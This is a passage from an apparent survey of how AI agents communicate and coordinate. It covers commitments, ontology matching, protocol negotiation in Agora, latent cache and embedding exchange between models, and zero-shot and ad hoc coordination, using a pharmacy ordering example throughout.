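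Frank Dignum, another of the nine, argued that commitments shift the problem rather than solve it, because they do not determine how an agent will behave. Chopra answered that commitments are meant to give both sides a test of whether an agent has complied, and that its behaviour is up to its designer. Chopra's view seems better for agents from different companies, which could not inspect each other's decision-making anyway. On this view, though, commitments are less useful where nothing happens to an agent that breaks them.

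Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that commitment explains plain statements of fact. Someone who says that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven is treating the time as a reliable sign, without promising anything. Singh replied that an agent can commit itself to the truth of a claim as well as to an action, and that he had formalised both kinds of commitment. On this view, the wholesaler's agent is accountable for saying that 200 boxes are in stock, even if it never promised to sell them.

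Singh also gave up on a universal list of message types. A price quote, for example, is the price of the last trade on a stock market, a firm offer in a shop, and the bid to beat in an auction. He suggested that each industry define its own messages by the commitments they create, using a common method for adding and refining messages. For the order, hospital pharmacies and wholesalers would decide together whether a quotation binds the seller and for how long.

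FIPA's definitions still saw little practical use. JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered message types modelled on FIPA's but did not implement their definitions because, according to Chopra and colleagues, doing so was difficult in practice. An optional component added some checks. For example, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, it prevents an agent from sending an `inform` message that contains an action instead of a statement. Developers also often used one type, such as FIPA's `inform` or KQML's `tell`, for everything, which removed most of the benefit of having types. Commitments also lacked software support, so programmers who might have used them went back to ordinary message formats.

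Petrova and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the failure to build a web of cooperating agents. They argue that the agents of the time could not reason well enough to do anything valuable, so companies had little reason to adopt complicated standards. That fits the revival of the subject since language models arrived, but better models have not necessarily solved the problem of the box.

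### Shared ontologies and how to match them

An ontology is an explicit list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. One for medicines might state that a carton contains boxes, that a box contains tablets, and that every product has a fixed number of tablets per box. If both agents use this ontology and the same product list, "200 boxes" means the same thing to both. A FIPA message can name its ontology, and a receiver that doesn't recognise the name can fail safely by replying with `not-understood`, which also tells the sender that the receiver has taken no action. But a receiver that recognises the word "box" won't send this reply, even if the sender means a box of a different size.

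The Semantic Web, a project of the early 2000s to publish data in a form that machines could interpret, relied on ontologies. According to Petrova and colleagues, it was hard to get many organisations to agree on them and expensive to annotate data with them. Companies that already have separate ontologies can try ontology matching instead, which means finding the concepts in one that correspond to concepts in the other.

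A matching program typically compares names, synonyms and neighbouring concepts and gives each candidate pair a score. In this invented example, it accepts pairs that score above 0.9, rejects those below 0.3 and sends the rest to a checker.

| Pharmacy's term | Wholesaler's term | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | 0.98 | Accepted |
| strength | dose per tablet | 0.55 | Sent to a checker |
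| ward | van route | 0.04 | Rejected |

The checker has usually been a human expert, who is accurate but expensive when an ontology has thousands of concepts. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) used language models instead, and only to check the uncertain pairs. They tested several models and prompt templates on tasks from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which regularly compares matching systems. Their method placed in the top two overall in the initiative's 2025 biomedical track, bio-ml.

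Evaluators usually compare a system's matches with a reference list. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference matches that it found. If the list has 100 matches and a system returns 90, of which 72 are correct, precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.72. F1, the usual way to combine them, is 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72), or about 0.76. A system can score well and still make a serious mistake, because these measures count a wrong match between two units of measurement the same as a wrong match between two obscure labels.

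The result of Lushnei and colleagues suggests that language models can take over some of the expert's work, but it helps less in the pharmacy case. The pair "box" and "box" scores so high that a system that checks only uncertain pairs would skip it. The match is correct, since both words mean a container that the company sells as one unit. But the boxes hold different numbers of tablets, and matching concepts does not compare such facts about the products.

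### What language models repair and what they miss

Developers now rely mostly on natural language and on schemas, which are machine-readable rules for the fields in a message. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a shift of meaning from data into models. The model works out what a message means when it arrives, so developers don't have to annotate every term in advance.

Models can repair many differences this way. If one agent writes `deliverBy` and the other expects `requiredDate`, a model can usually connect the two without a translation table. It can also recognise a synonym or rearrange an address. Context often helps with units as well. For example, a model can infer that a forecast of 50 degrees for London in October is in Fahrenheit, because 50 degrees Celsius would be absurdly hot.

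The order for 200 boxes contains no such clue. The wholesaler's agent looks up the product, finds a box of 100 and has a complete, sensible order, so the message gives it no reason to ask about the size. A more capable model might ask more often, but it cannot recover a box size that the pharmacy never sent. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) warn of this kind of error when one agent asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit and another has a tool that returns Celsius. They do not measure how often models make this error.

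A schema can catch different mistakes, such as an order with no quantity or one that gives the quantity as a word. Marro and colleagues point out that agents also need to know what a field stands for. Their example is a `temperature` field, which might hold the temperature in central London in degrees Celsius. A receiver that knows only that the field holds a number can still misuse the value after storing it correctly.

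The pharmacy can get more out of a schema by requiring the facts that would expose a disagreement:

```json
{"product": "example tablets 5 mg", "boxes": 200,
 "tabletsPerBox": 20, "totalTablets": 4000,
 "deliverBy": "2026-10-09"}
```

The schema can require all of these fields and allow only whole numbers. The standard JSON Schema language cannot check that 200 × 20 = 4,000, so that check needs a few lines of ordinary code. The wholesaler's code can also compare the 20 with the 100 in its catalogue and stop the order before anyone packs it.

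### Agreeing on a written protocol

Calling a language model for every message is expensive, and the model may interpret the same sentence differently at different times. Fixed formats are cheap and consistent, but somebody has to design and program each one. In Agora, a system that Marro and colleagues built, agents use established standards for very common exchanges, natural language for rare ones, and formats they negotiate themselves for those in between.

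When two agents notice they keep having the same exchange, they write a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what each field means. Each agent can then have its model write a routine, a program that handles its side of the exchange. Later messages carry the body of the request, the document's hash (a short code computed from its text), and a list of places to download the document. The receiver recomputes the hash to check that it has the right version. If the receiver has no routine for that document, its model reads the document and answers. If a routine fails, the agents go back to natural language.

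In a first demonstration, an agent that managed bookings for guided tours in London repeatedly asked another agent for the weather. The agents, which ran on different models (Llama 3 and GPT-4o), agreed that a request would contain a location and a date, and that a reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating this and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model fees, compared with an average of $0.020 for one exchange in natural language. If the routines cost almost nothing to run, the agreement saves money from the third use onward.

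The second demonstration had 100 agents: 85 assistants and 15 that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. They ran on three models and two kinds of database. The researchers told the agents where to find each other but not what information the others required, then gave them 1,000 queries. The run cost $36.23 in natural language and $7.67 with Agora, about 79 per cent less. The saving grew as agents shared documents through three common databases. Some assistants sent far more queries than others, which probably favoured Agora, because a routine saves money only when agents use it repeatedly.

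These figures measure cost, and a cheap exchange can still be wrong. Matching hashes show that two agents have the same text, but the agents may still interpret it differently. If the pharmacy's agent and the wholesaler's agent define a `quantity` field as "the number of boxes" but mean different things by "box", each will write a routine based on its own meaning, and the routines will repeat the error automatically. A shared document could also spread the error to agents that took no part in writing it. Agents can use a protocol document to settle units if they think to include them, as the weather agents did when they wrote "degrees Celsius".

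Later evidence on Agora appears thin. Yuan and colleagues included it in a comparison of 18 protocols, but they examined the designs and didn't run the systems. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) describes Agora in a survey of protocols. The paper's experiment ran three protocols on 300 web tasks and measured, among other things, how many tasks the agents completed and how long they took. These measurements are useful for choosing software, but a completed task doesn't show that two agents gave a term such as "box" the same meaning.

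### Checking the meaning of an order

Two companies can catch most mistakes of this kind with a short exchange before the first order for each product.

1. **Restate units and conditions.** The pharmacy's agent asks for 4,000 tablets of 5 mg, by 17:00 on Friday 9 October, with no change of brand unless the pharmacist agrees. The wholesaler's agent restates the order using its own catalogue, as 40 boxes of 100. If it just repeats "200 boxes", both agents will approve the phrase and still disagree about it.

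2. **Validate against a schema.** Software checks that the order has every required field, that the numbers multiply correctly, and that the box size matches the catalogue. This step should use ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time.

3. **Confirm by example.** The agents work through small cases in which the likely readings give different answers. The pharmacy's agent asks how many tablets will arrive if it orders one box. An answer of 100 exposes the problem at once, while a question such as "Do we agree on what a box is?" invites a yes. For the conditions, it can ask what the wholesaler will do if only 3,000 tablets are in stock on Thursday.

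4. **Log the agreed reading.** Both companies store the restated order, the answers to the examples, and the versions of the schema and catalogue that they used. They write the commitment to deliver in the same terms, so a later dispute is about 4,000 tablets and not about the word "box".

The exchange takes several messages, so going through it for every weekly order would be wasteful. The agents can reuse the logged reading as long as the versions stay the same. If the wholesaler starts to sell the tablets in boxes of 50, its catalogue gets a new version number, and the agents repeat the exchange before the next order.

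## Passing internal representations between different models

The checks on an order all use text, which takes time to produce. The pharmacy's model has to turn its internal lists of numbers, called vectors, into words one piece at a time, and the wholesaler's model then turns the words into vectors of its own. A short message may also omit the sender's uncertainty and any alternative hypotheses, as Liu (2026) notes in *Beyond tokens*. That paper surveys attempts to pass the vectors directly, which researchers call latent communication.

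### Why the coordinates differ

Training starts from random weights and takes examples in random order, so two models represent the same content with different vectors. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues trained one small network several times on the same images of handwritten digits. The distances between the images' vectors were about the same each time, but the coordinates changed.

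They also compared the vectors that two older systems, FastText and Word2Vec, assign to the same English words. The two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Their solution is to describe an item by its similarity to a fixed list of other items, called anchors, that both models have processed. If e(x) is a model's vector for item x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is:

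```
r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)) )

where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

Suppose each model's space has only two dimensions, and the wholesaler's space is the pharmacy's space turned by 90 degrees. The anchors are "syrup" and "tablet".

| | Pharmacy's model | Wholesaler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "syrup" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Vector for "tablet" | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
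| Vector for "capsule" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Similarity of "capsule" to "syrup" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of "capsule" to "tablet" | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Comparing the two vectors for "capsule" directly would give a similarity of 0, as if they were unrelated. But the word's relative representation is (0.80, 0.96) in both models.

It stays the same under rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, because these don't change angles, but shifting the vectors can change it. For example, if the wholesaler's model also added 1 to the first coordinate of every vector, its similarity between "capsule" and "syrup" would rise from 0.80 to 0.95. Many networks centre their vectors, which removes such shifts, but the method cannot correct for one model stretching some directions more than others.

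With 300 anchors, the similarity between FastText and Word2Vec rose from 0.01 to 0.86. Moschella and colleagues then attached one language model to a classifier trained on another model's relative representations. In sorting questions by type, this combination scored 75.9 out of 100, compared with 88.1 when both parts came from the same model and 21.5 when parts from different models used ordinary vectors. Image models did worse. One ImageNet classifier fell from 72.6 with its own encoder to between 37 and 44 with others. The classifiers also had to learn from relative representations from the start, so a developer could not feed these representations directly to an existing language model.

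### Training a translator for two language models

More recent work trains a translator between models that have already been trained. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a series of layers. At each layer it stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. These stored vectors are called the key-value (KV) cache.

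In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues joined models through their caches. Two models, a sharer and a receiver, process the same question. A small network called a fuser then computes a correction from both caches, and the receiver answers using the corrected cache:

```
new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sharer's cache)
```

A gate at each layer switches the correction on or off. The team left both models unchanged and trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general-purpose samples. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and the sharers were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Across four multiple-choice benchmarks, the method, known as C2C, scored an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than exchanging text, depending on the sharer, and was 1.5 to 14 times as fast. The largest speed-up came with a sharer that often failed to follow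 instructions and wrote far too much.

The team's own control experiments make the accuracy gain look less like communication. These are averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from their scores:

| Set-up for Qwen3-0.6B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 |
| Alone, after further training on the same data | 41.5 |
| With text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| With C2C and a copy of itself | 46.4 |
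| With C2C and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

C2C added 11 points, but the receiver gained more than 9 of those when the sharer was a copy of itself. Using a different model added only about 1.5 more. The text exchange also had no training comparable to the fuser's. When the team replaced the receiver's cache with a translated one instead of adding a correction, accuracy fell to 20.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

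Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, used a simpler method. They paused the second model at layer 26, replaced its vector for the last token of the prompt with the first model's vector, and let the second model continue. This method needs no training, although they also tried mapping one model's vectors to the other's with a single matrix fitted to 3,072 ordinary sentences.

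Their main pair was Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested on seven sets of 100 questions. They report that the method used less than a quarter of the computation of a debate in text and scored up to 27 per cent higher in relative terms. The largest gain was on formal logic, where the method scored 47 per cent against the debate's 37. On school mathematics the debate did better, scoring 75 per cent against the method's 64, or 66 with the matrix. The method also worked between some models from different families, but not reliably. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed its vector to Gemma-2-2B, the pair scored 73.0 for writing biographies, above the debate's 49.3 but below the 83.0 that Gemma scored alone.

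C2C needs a separate fuser for each direction between each pair of models, so the number of fusers rises quickly as models are added. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) proposes a shared cache space, with one adapter into it and one out of it per model. As with a common message format, each new model then needs only its own two adapters. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) instead combines several translators through a gate, which gives more capacity for caches that differ in form. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) is designed for unchanged models that split text into tokens differently, as models from two developers often do.

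*Think Before You Speak* (2026) combines the two models' caches by weighted average, without training. This raised the receiving model's performance, sometimes above that of either model alone, and produced the first token much sooner than exchanging text did. However, the caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments covered only Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer.

### Whether the content gets across

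If both models have the question, a better answer doesn't show that one received information from the other. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether information had passed between the models in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the sender four random facts, each linking an invented name to an invented word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word, and could only guess without the sender's facts.

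When both agents ran the same Qwen3-8B model and the sender passed on its cache, the receiver got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. It scored 23 to 25 per cent when the cache held irrelevant facts. The team detected no transfer of the facts with C2C's released translator. C2C was trained on cases where both models had the same text, so this was a hard test for it. The pharmacy still needs a channel that can pass this test, because only its own agent has the information about which patients react to the coating.

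Cheng and colleagues also tested agents that shared one model on ordinary benchmarks, replacing the cache with one from a different question. In the Qwen3 tests, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On one set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points while swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4, so the receiver benefited from having a cache but hardly at all from its contents.

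Zhang and Emu (2026) found in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that content mattered more in some cases. On a mathematics benchmark, a cache from another agent improved Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points. A cache made from a different question still gave 8.3 of those points, so the other 6.7 depended on the right content. With the larger Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the content was wrong.

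Ramesh and Li did give one agent private information. They told it, for example, that Alice was at the Acropolis and asked the other which country she was in. The second agent answered 83 per cent of questions correctly when it received vectors and 77 per cent when it received text, but both agents were copies of the same Llama model. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which also tries to shrink C2C's fuser, includes a test in which two models see different contexts. More tests of this kind would be more useful to the pharmacy than another gain on questions that both models can see.

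### Translating embeddings without matching examples

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search software uses to find texts on similar subjects. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated such vectors between models without needing the same text encoded by both. Their method, vec2vec, trains adapters that convert each model's vectors into and out of a shared space. The training rewards translations that a second network cannot distinguish from the target model's real vectors. It also penalises changes to a vector after translation there and back, and distortion of the similarities between texts.

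The researchers built translators between pairs of five text encoders, which had 109 to 278 million parameters, using a million passages for each side of a translator. In a test with 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translated one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. On hospital patient records, the range was 1 to 100 per cent. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

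Jha and colleagues studied vec2vec partly for its security implications, and did not compare it with sending text. They showed that someone who steals only the vectors can learn about the documents behind them. For some pairs of models, they recovered information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails. The recovered text was imprecise; for example, an expense report ready for approval came back as an "upcoming expense statement". That may be enough for a thief, but a medication order has to preserve the difference between 5 mg and 50 mg.

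### Do models converge?

Jha and colleagues took their idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence was that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with the same kind of data and training objective share enough structure for a translator between them to be learned without matched examples.

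Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations don't really match. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. In the pharmacy example, two models might both place "capsule" next to "tablet", but at different distances.

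Another objection is that some of the similarity must come from the models' shared architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common measure of overall similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mainly in how they processed their input, and much less in the later steps that lead to an answer.

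The dispute is still open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but accepts that the measures are inconsistent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies to Gröger and colleagues that their correction may have removed real agreement, because it can depend on picking the highest score across many layers.

If Huh and colleagues are right, translators should get easier to build as models grow, and one simple mapping might work for most subjects. If models agree only about which items are neighbours, a translator could find the right topic but would need examples from each specialist field to place an item precisely. The poor results on some patient records fit this second view, although weaknesses in the training method could also explain them. If models agree mainly about their input, a translator might pass on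 what the pharmacy's model has read more reliably than what it has concluded. A working translator doesn't prove that two models' representations are alike, because a large enough network can learn to connect spaces that are not very similar.

### Vectors or text between companies

Latent communication requires access to a model's internals. Ramesh and Li acknowledge that their method doesn't work through an ordinary paid interface that returns only text. The pharmacy and the wholesaler would both need models they can run themselves, or a provider that exposes its caches. Each would also give up some of the privacy that A2A preserves. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches instead of text could limit what is exposed, but the recovered emails are a reason to test this claim before relying on it.

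Updates are a second problem. A translator is fitted to particular versions of two models, so the companies would have to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, whenever either model changed. With A2A, the pharmacy might not notice that the wholesaler had changed its model, because the new model could still read the text it received. If the companies exchanged vectors instead, vectors made for the old model might still have the right length, and the new model might produce a fluent but wrong reply.

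People also cannot read the messages. Cheng and colleagues point out that a relayed cache leaves no transcript, so the pharmacist could not check what her agent had sent to the wholesaler's agent. The companies could send a text copy as well, but somebody would have to verify that it matched the cache, and writing it would use up much of the time saved.

These drawbacks are much smaller when one company runs both agents on the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its experiments to that case, because joining caches directly is valid only when the agents share the same parameters and method of encoding word positions. Between companies, text is better for sending an order, and vectors are at most a possible supplement for sending large amounts of background material.

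No standard appears to exist for exchanging internal representations between developers. Such a standard would have to specify a shared space or a list of anchors, and a way to identify model versions. Liu still lists translation between architectures and common methods of evaluation as research problems. Standards bodies are working on the messages between agents instead. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol, developed with the standards body Ecma International, that connects agents through adapters and leaves their internal reasoning unchanged.

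## Coordinating with a partner never met in training

Agents that exchange text can ask each other questions, but sometimes they must act before an answer arrives. Suppose the connection fails halfway through an urgent order. The wholesaler's agent can phone the pharmacy on any of ten lines, but the pharmacy's agent can monitor only one. Nine lines are equally good, and the tenth, the main switchboard, is slightly slower. Neither company has told the other which line to use. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination because the agents must coordinate on the first attempt, without having practised together.

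### Why practice with a copy misleads

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the same puzzle with levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 with its copies. Another developer's agent does the same, but probably with a different lever. If each agent is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, two agents from different developers match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever, but self-play never leads to that choice because an agent and its copies can earn 1 on any of the other nine.

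In the earlier game about who confirms last, nothing distinguished the two routines. This game is easier because one lever differs from the others. Both companies' agents should likewise use the switchboard because it stands out.

### Training across a game's symmetries

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, relies on symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9-point lever is not. The two training methods have these objectives:

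```
Self-play:   maximise J(π¹, π²)
Other-Play:  maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ
```

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' policies (their rules for choosing actions), and J is the expected score. Φ is the set of symmetries, and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after relabelling by one of them.

The policy "pull lever 3", where lever 3 is worth 1 point, has an expected score of 1/9 because, after a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine better levers. Relabelling never moves the odd lever, so choosing it scores 0.9. In practice, the training program randomly relabels the levers separately for each player in every game. A private convention about lever 3 then earns little, because the partner's lever 3 is usually a different one.

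Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or rank and score up to 25 points by playing the cards in order. The colours are interchangeable, so the team used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs, and paired every agent with the others.

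| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents scored almost 24 with themselves but far lower with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean that it would discard its first card, while its partner associated the same hint with playing the second card. Other-Play removed most of this problem and barely lowered the agents' scores with themselves. Card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, helped even more when used without Other-Play. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what the cards show. In a small trial, people also scored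 higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent.

Other-Play only prevents conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. The developer also has to supply the list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues stress in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that these are computationally hard to find. They instead trained a series of agents, each to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this earlier without success, but it became competitive when all the agents in the series were trained at the same time.

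### What developers may agree on beforehand

Other-Play works between two companies only if both use it. Hu and colleagues assumed that developers could agree on a training method but had no common labels for the actions, so they could not agree to pick "lever 3". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) argues that this left the problem underspecified, defines it exactly, and shows that Other-Play does not always solve it.

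Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. Whether they match in the first round is luck. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they choose at random again.

If both players follow the same rule, they average 0.5, because half the time they match by luck and are then sure to gain a point. But if one repeats and the other switches, a lucky match always leads to a mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. Other-Play cannot choose between the rules because it relabels the levers once for the whole game, not each round, so "repeat" and "switch" work equally well under any labels. In the team's experiments, some training runs produced the "repeat" rule and others the "switch" rule.

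Developers can fix this by breaking such ties in a way they can all reproduce. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play, uses a scoring function agreed in advance to give each one a number, and keeps the policy with the highest number. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, the scoring function was a neural network with random weights generated from a shared seed. Before scoring a record of play, the program replaced its labels with numbers in order of appearance, so the developers didn't need common labels. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal for the problem as they defined it, and with up to 32 policies to choose from, it came close to the best possible score in two test games.

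They nevertheless concluded that this was the wrong problem to solve, because a shared random scoring function is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to do without. They suggested that developers should be able to share high-level ideas for a training method but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they accept that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. The objection matters less for the pharmacy and the wholesaler, since a standards body could publish a scoring function as easily as a message format. It could not easily publish a complete list of symmetries for ordering medicines.

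If developers share only ideas, their programs will differ in many small ways. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences spoil Other-Play. They wrote 22 variants of the code, varying details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. Eleven variants played too poorly with themselves to be worth testing. In the other eleven, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants, a difference well within the margin of error. The result is encouraging, but it covers one game and one method, and one team wrote all the variants. Programs written by two companies from the same description might differ more.

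### Language models and "natural" conventions

Agents built on language models share labels, namely words. People often use such clues to coordinate, for example by going to a famous landmark when they have lost each other in a city. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do something similar.

In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog. It can switch on a light as a signal without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the second player see the animal. The second player then guesses the animal, earning 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. Players who have agreed on what the light means can use it to earn 10 points, but strangers do better to remove the wall, which guarantees a net 5.

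Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each model justified its choice in its written reasoning as the usual or natural one. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, found the safe strategy when larger ones did not. More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" or translating the game into German changed how often models chose the safe option, although the payoffs were the same.

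Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the same code, so it could coordinate with itself. To test whether other models could do the same, Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, but this made their coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. It always switched on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

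Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents the same short text of general principles for coordination. With it, pairs of different models consistently removed the wall and earned their 5 points. The text also helped in a range of the other small games. Treutlein and colleagues would allow this kind of agreement, and such a text could accompany a protocol such as A2A. It would still have to work for tasks much messier than guessing an animal.

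### Partners who have agreed to nothing

Ad hoc teamwork covers the harder case, in which the wholesaler's developer may never have heard of Other-Play. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues formally challenged researchers to create an agent that can work well with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the work that followed. The agent has had no chance to arrange roles or train with its teammates. It cannot change how they make decisions, though its actions may influence theirs. Everyone shares a common objective, even if some also have aims of their own that don't conflict with it. The last assumption rules out a wholesaler that knowingly promises the same stock twice.

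In the lever game, choosing the 0.9 lever is sensible only if the partner reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent designed to do well with ordinary self-play agents should choose one of the nine better levers. It will match its partner only a ninth of the time, but the 0.9 lever would give no reward, because self-play agents never pull it.

Many ad hoc agents therefore try to identify the partner from its behaviour. The developer supplies a list of types, each with a rule for how such a partner acts, and the agent updates the probability of each type after every move. Suppose a hospital's robot keeps meeting another company's robot in a corridor. They can pass if both move to their own left or both to their own right. One type of partner goes left 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the hospital's robot starts by treating the two types as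 equally likely.

| Moves seen | Weight for the 90% type | Weight for the 20% type | Probability of the 90% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Left | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 82% |
| Left, left | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 95% |
| Left, left, right | 0.405 × 0.1 = 0.0405 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 72% |

Each probability is one weight divided by the sum of both weights. After one left move, the chance that the other robot will go left next time is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77 per cent, so the hospital's robot should go left too.

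The calculation gives a misleading result if the partner is of neither type. If a partner goes left 11 times in 20, the update gives a probability of about 90 per cent to the type that goes left only 20 per cent of the time. The hospital's robot would then go right, although its partner goes left more often than not. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent across the listed types, so a high figure means only that one type fits better than the other. A developer can have the robot check whether the better-fitting type predicts the partner's moves well, and stop or ask for help if it doesn't.

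Developers get their types from experts, from recorded behaviour or from training. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that used programs written by a large class of students for an assignment. Some methods assume that the agent can see the whole situation and everything its teammates do, at least during training. *RecBayes* (2025) removes this requirement. That would suit the pharmacy's agent, which sees the wholesaler's messages but not its warehouse.

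### Practising with many different partners

Instead of writing down types, a developer can train a population of varied partners and then train the agent to do well with all of them. The difficult part is getting real variety, since ten training runs may produce ten versions of the same strategy. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, saves copies of each partner at different stages of training, so the agent also meets unskilled partners. Another, maximum entropy population-based training, gives partners a bonus for actions that the rest of the population rarely takes:

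```
bonus = −α × log(average probability of the action across the population)
```

The constant α sets how much variety counts relative to doing the task. The bonus is 0.69α for an action the population takes half the time and 4.6α for one it takes one time in a hundred. The agent then practises most with the partners it finds hardest to work with.

The agent may still do badly with a partner unlike those it trained with. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person, includes a deliberately hard test. The robot trained with five simulated people, chosen because they cared most about speed, and then worked with 625 others. Performance dropped significantly, almost entirely because the robot adapted poorly to new preferences. The drop was much smaller when the training group was larger or when both groups were drawn evenly from the whole population. So the choice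 of training partners can matter as well as their number. A pharmacy agent trained only with wholesalers that put speed first could have the same trouble with one that puts cost first.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues more broadly that agents trained with populations of partners are often tied to one task and adapt little beyond what they met in training. It proposes tests in which an agent must adapt using its interaction history, without further training. *ConventionPlay* (2026) builds some of its test partners independently of every training population. Otherwise, an agent can appear to work with strangers when its test partners are very similar to the ones it trained with.

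### Working with a team of strangers

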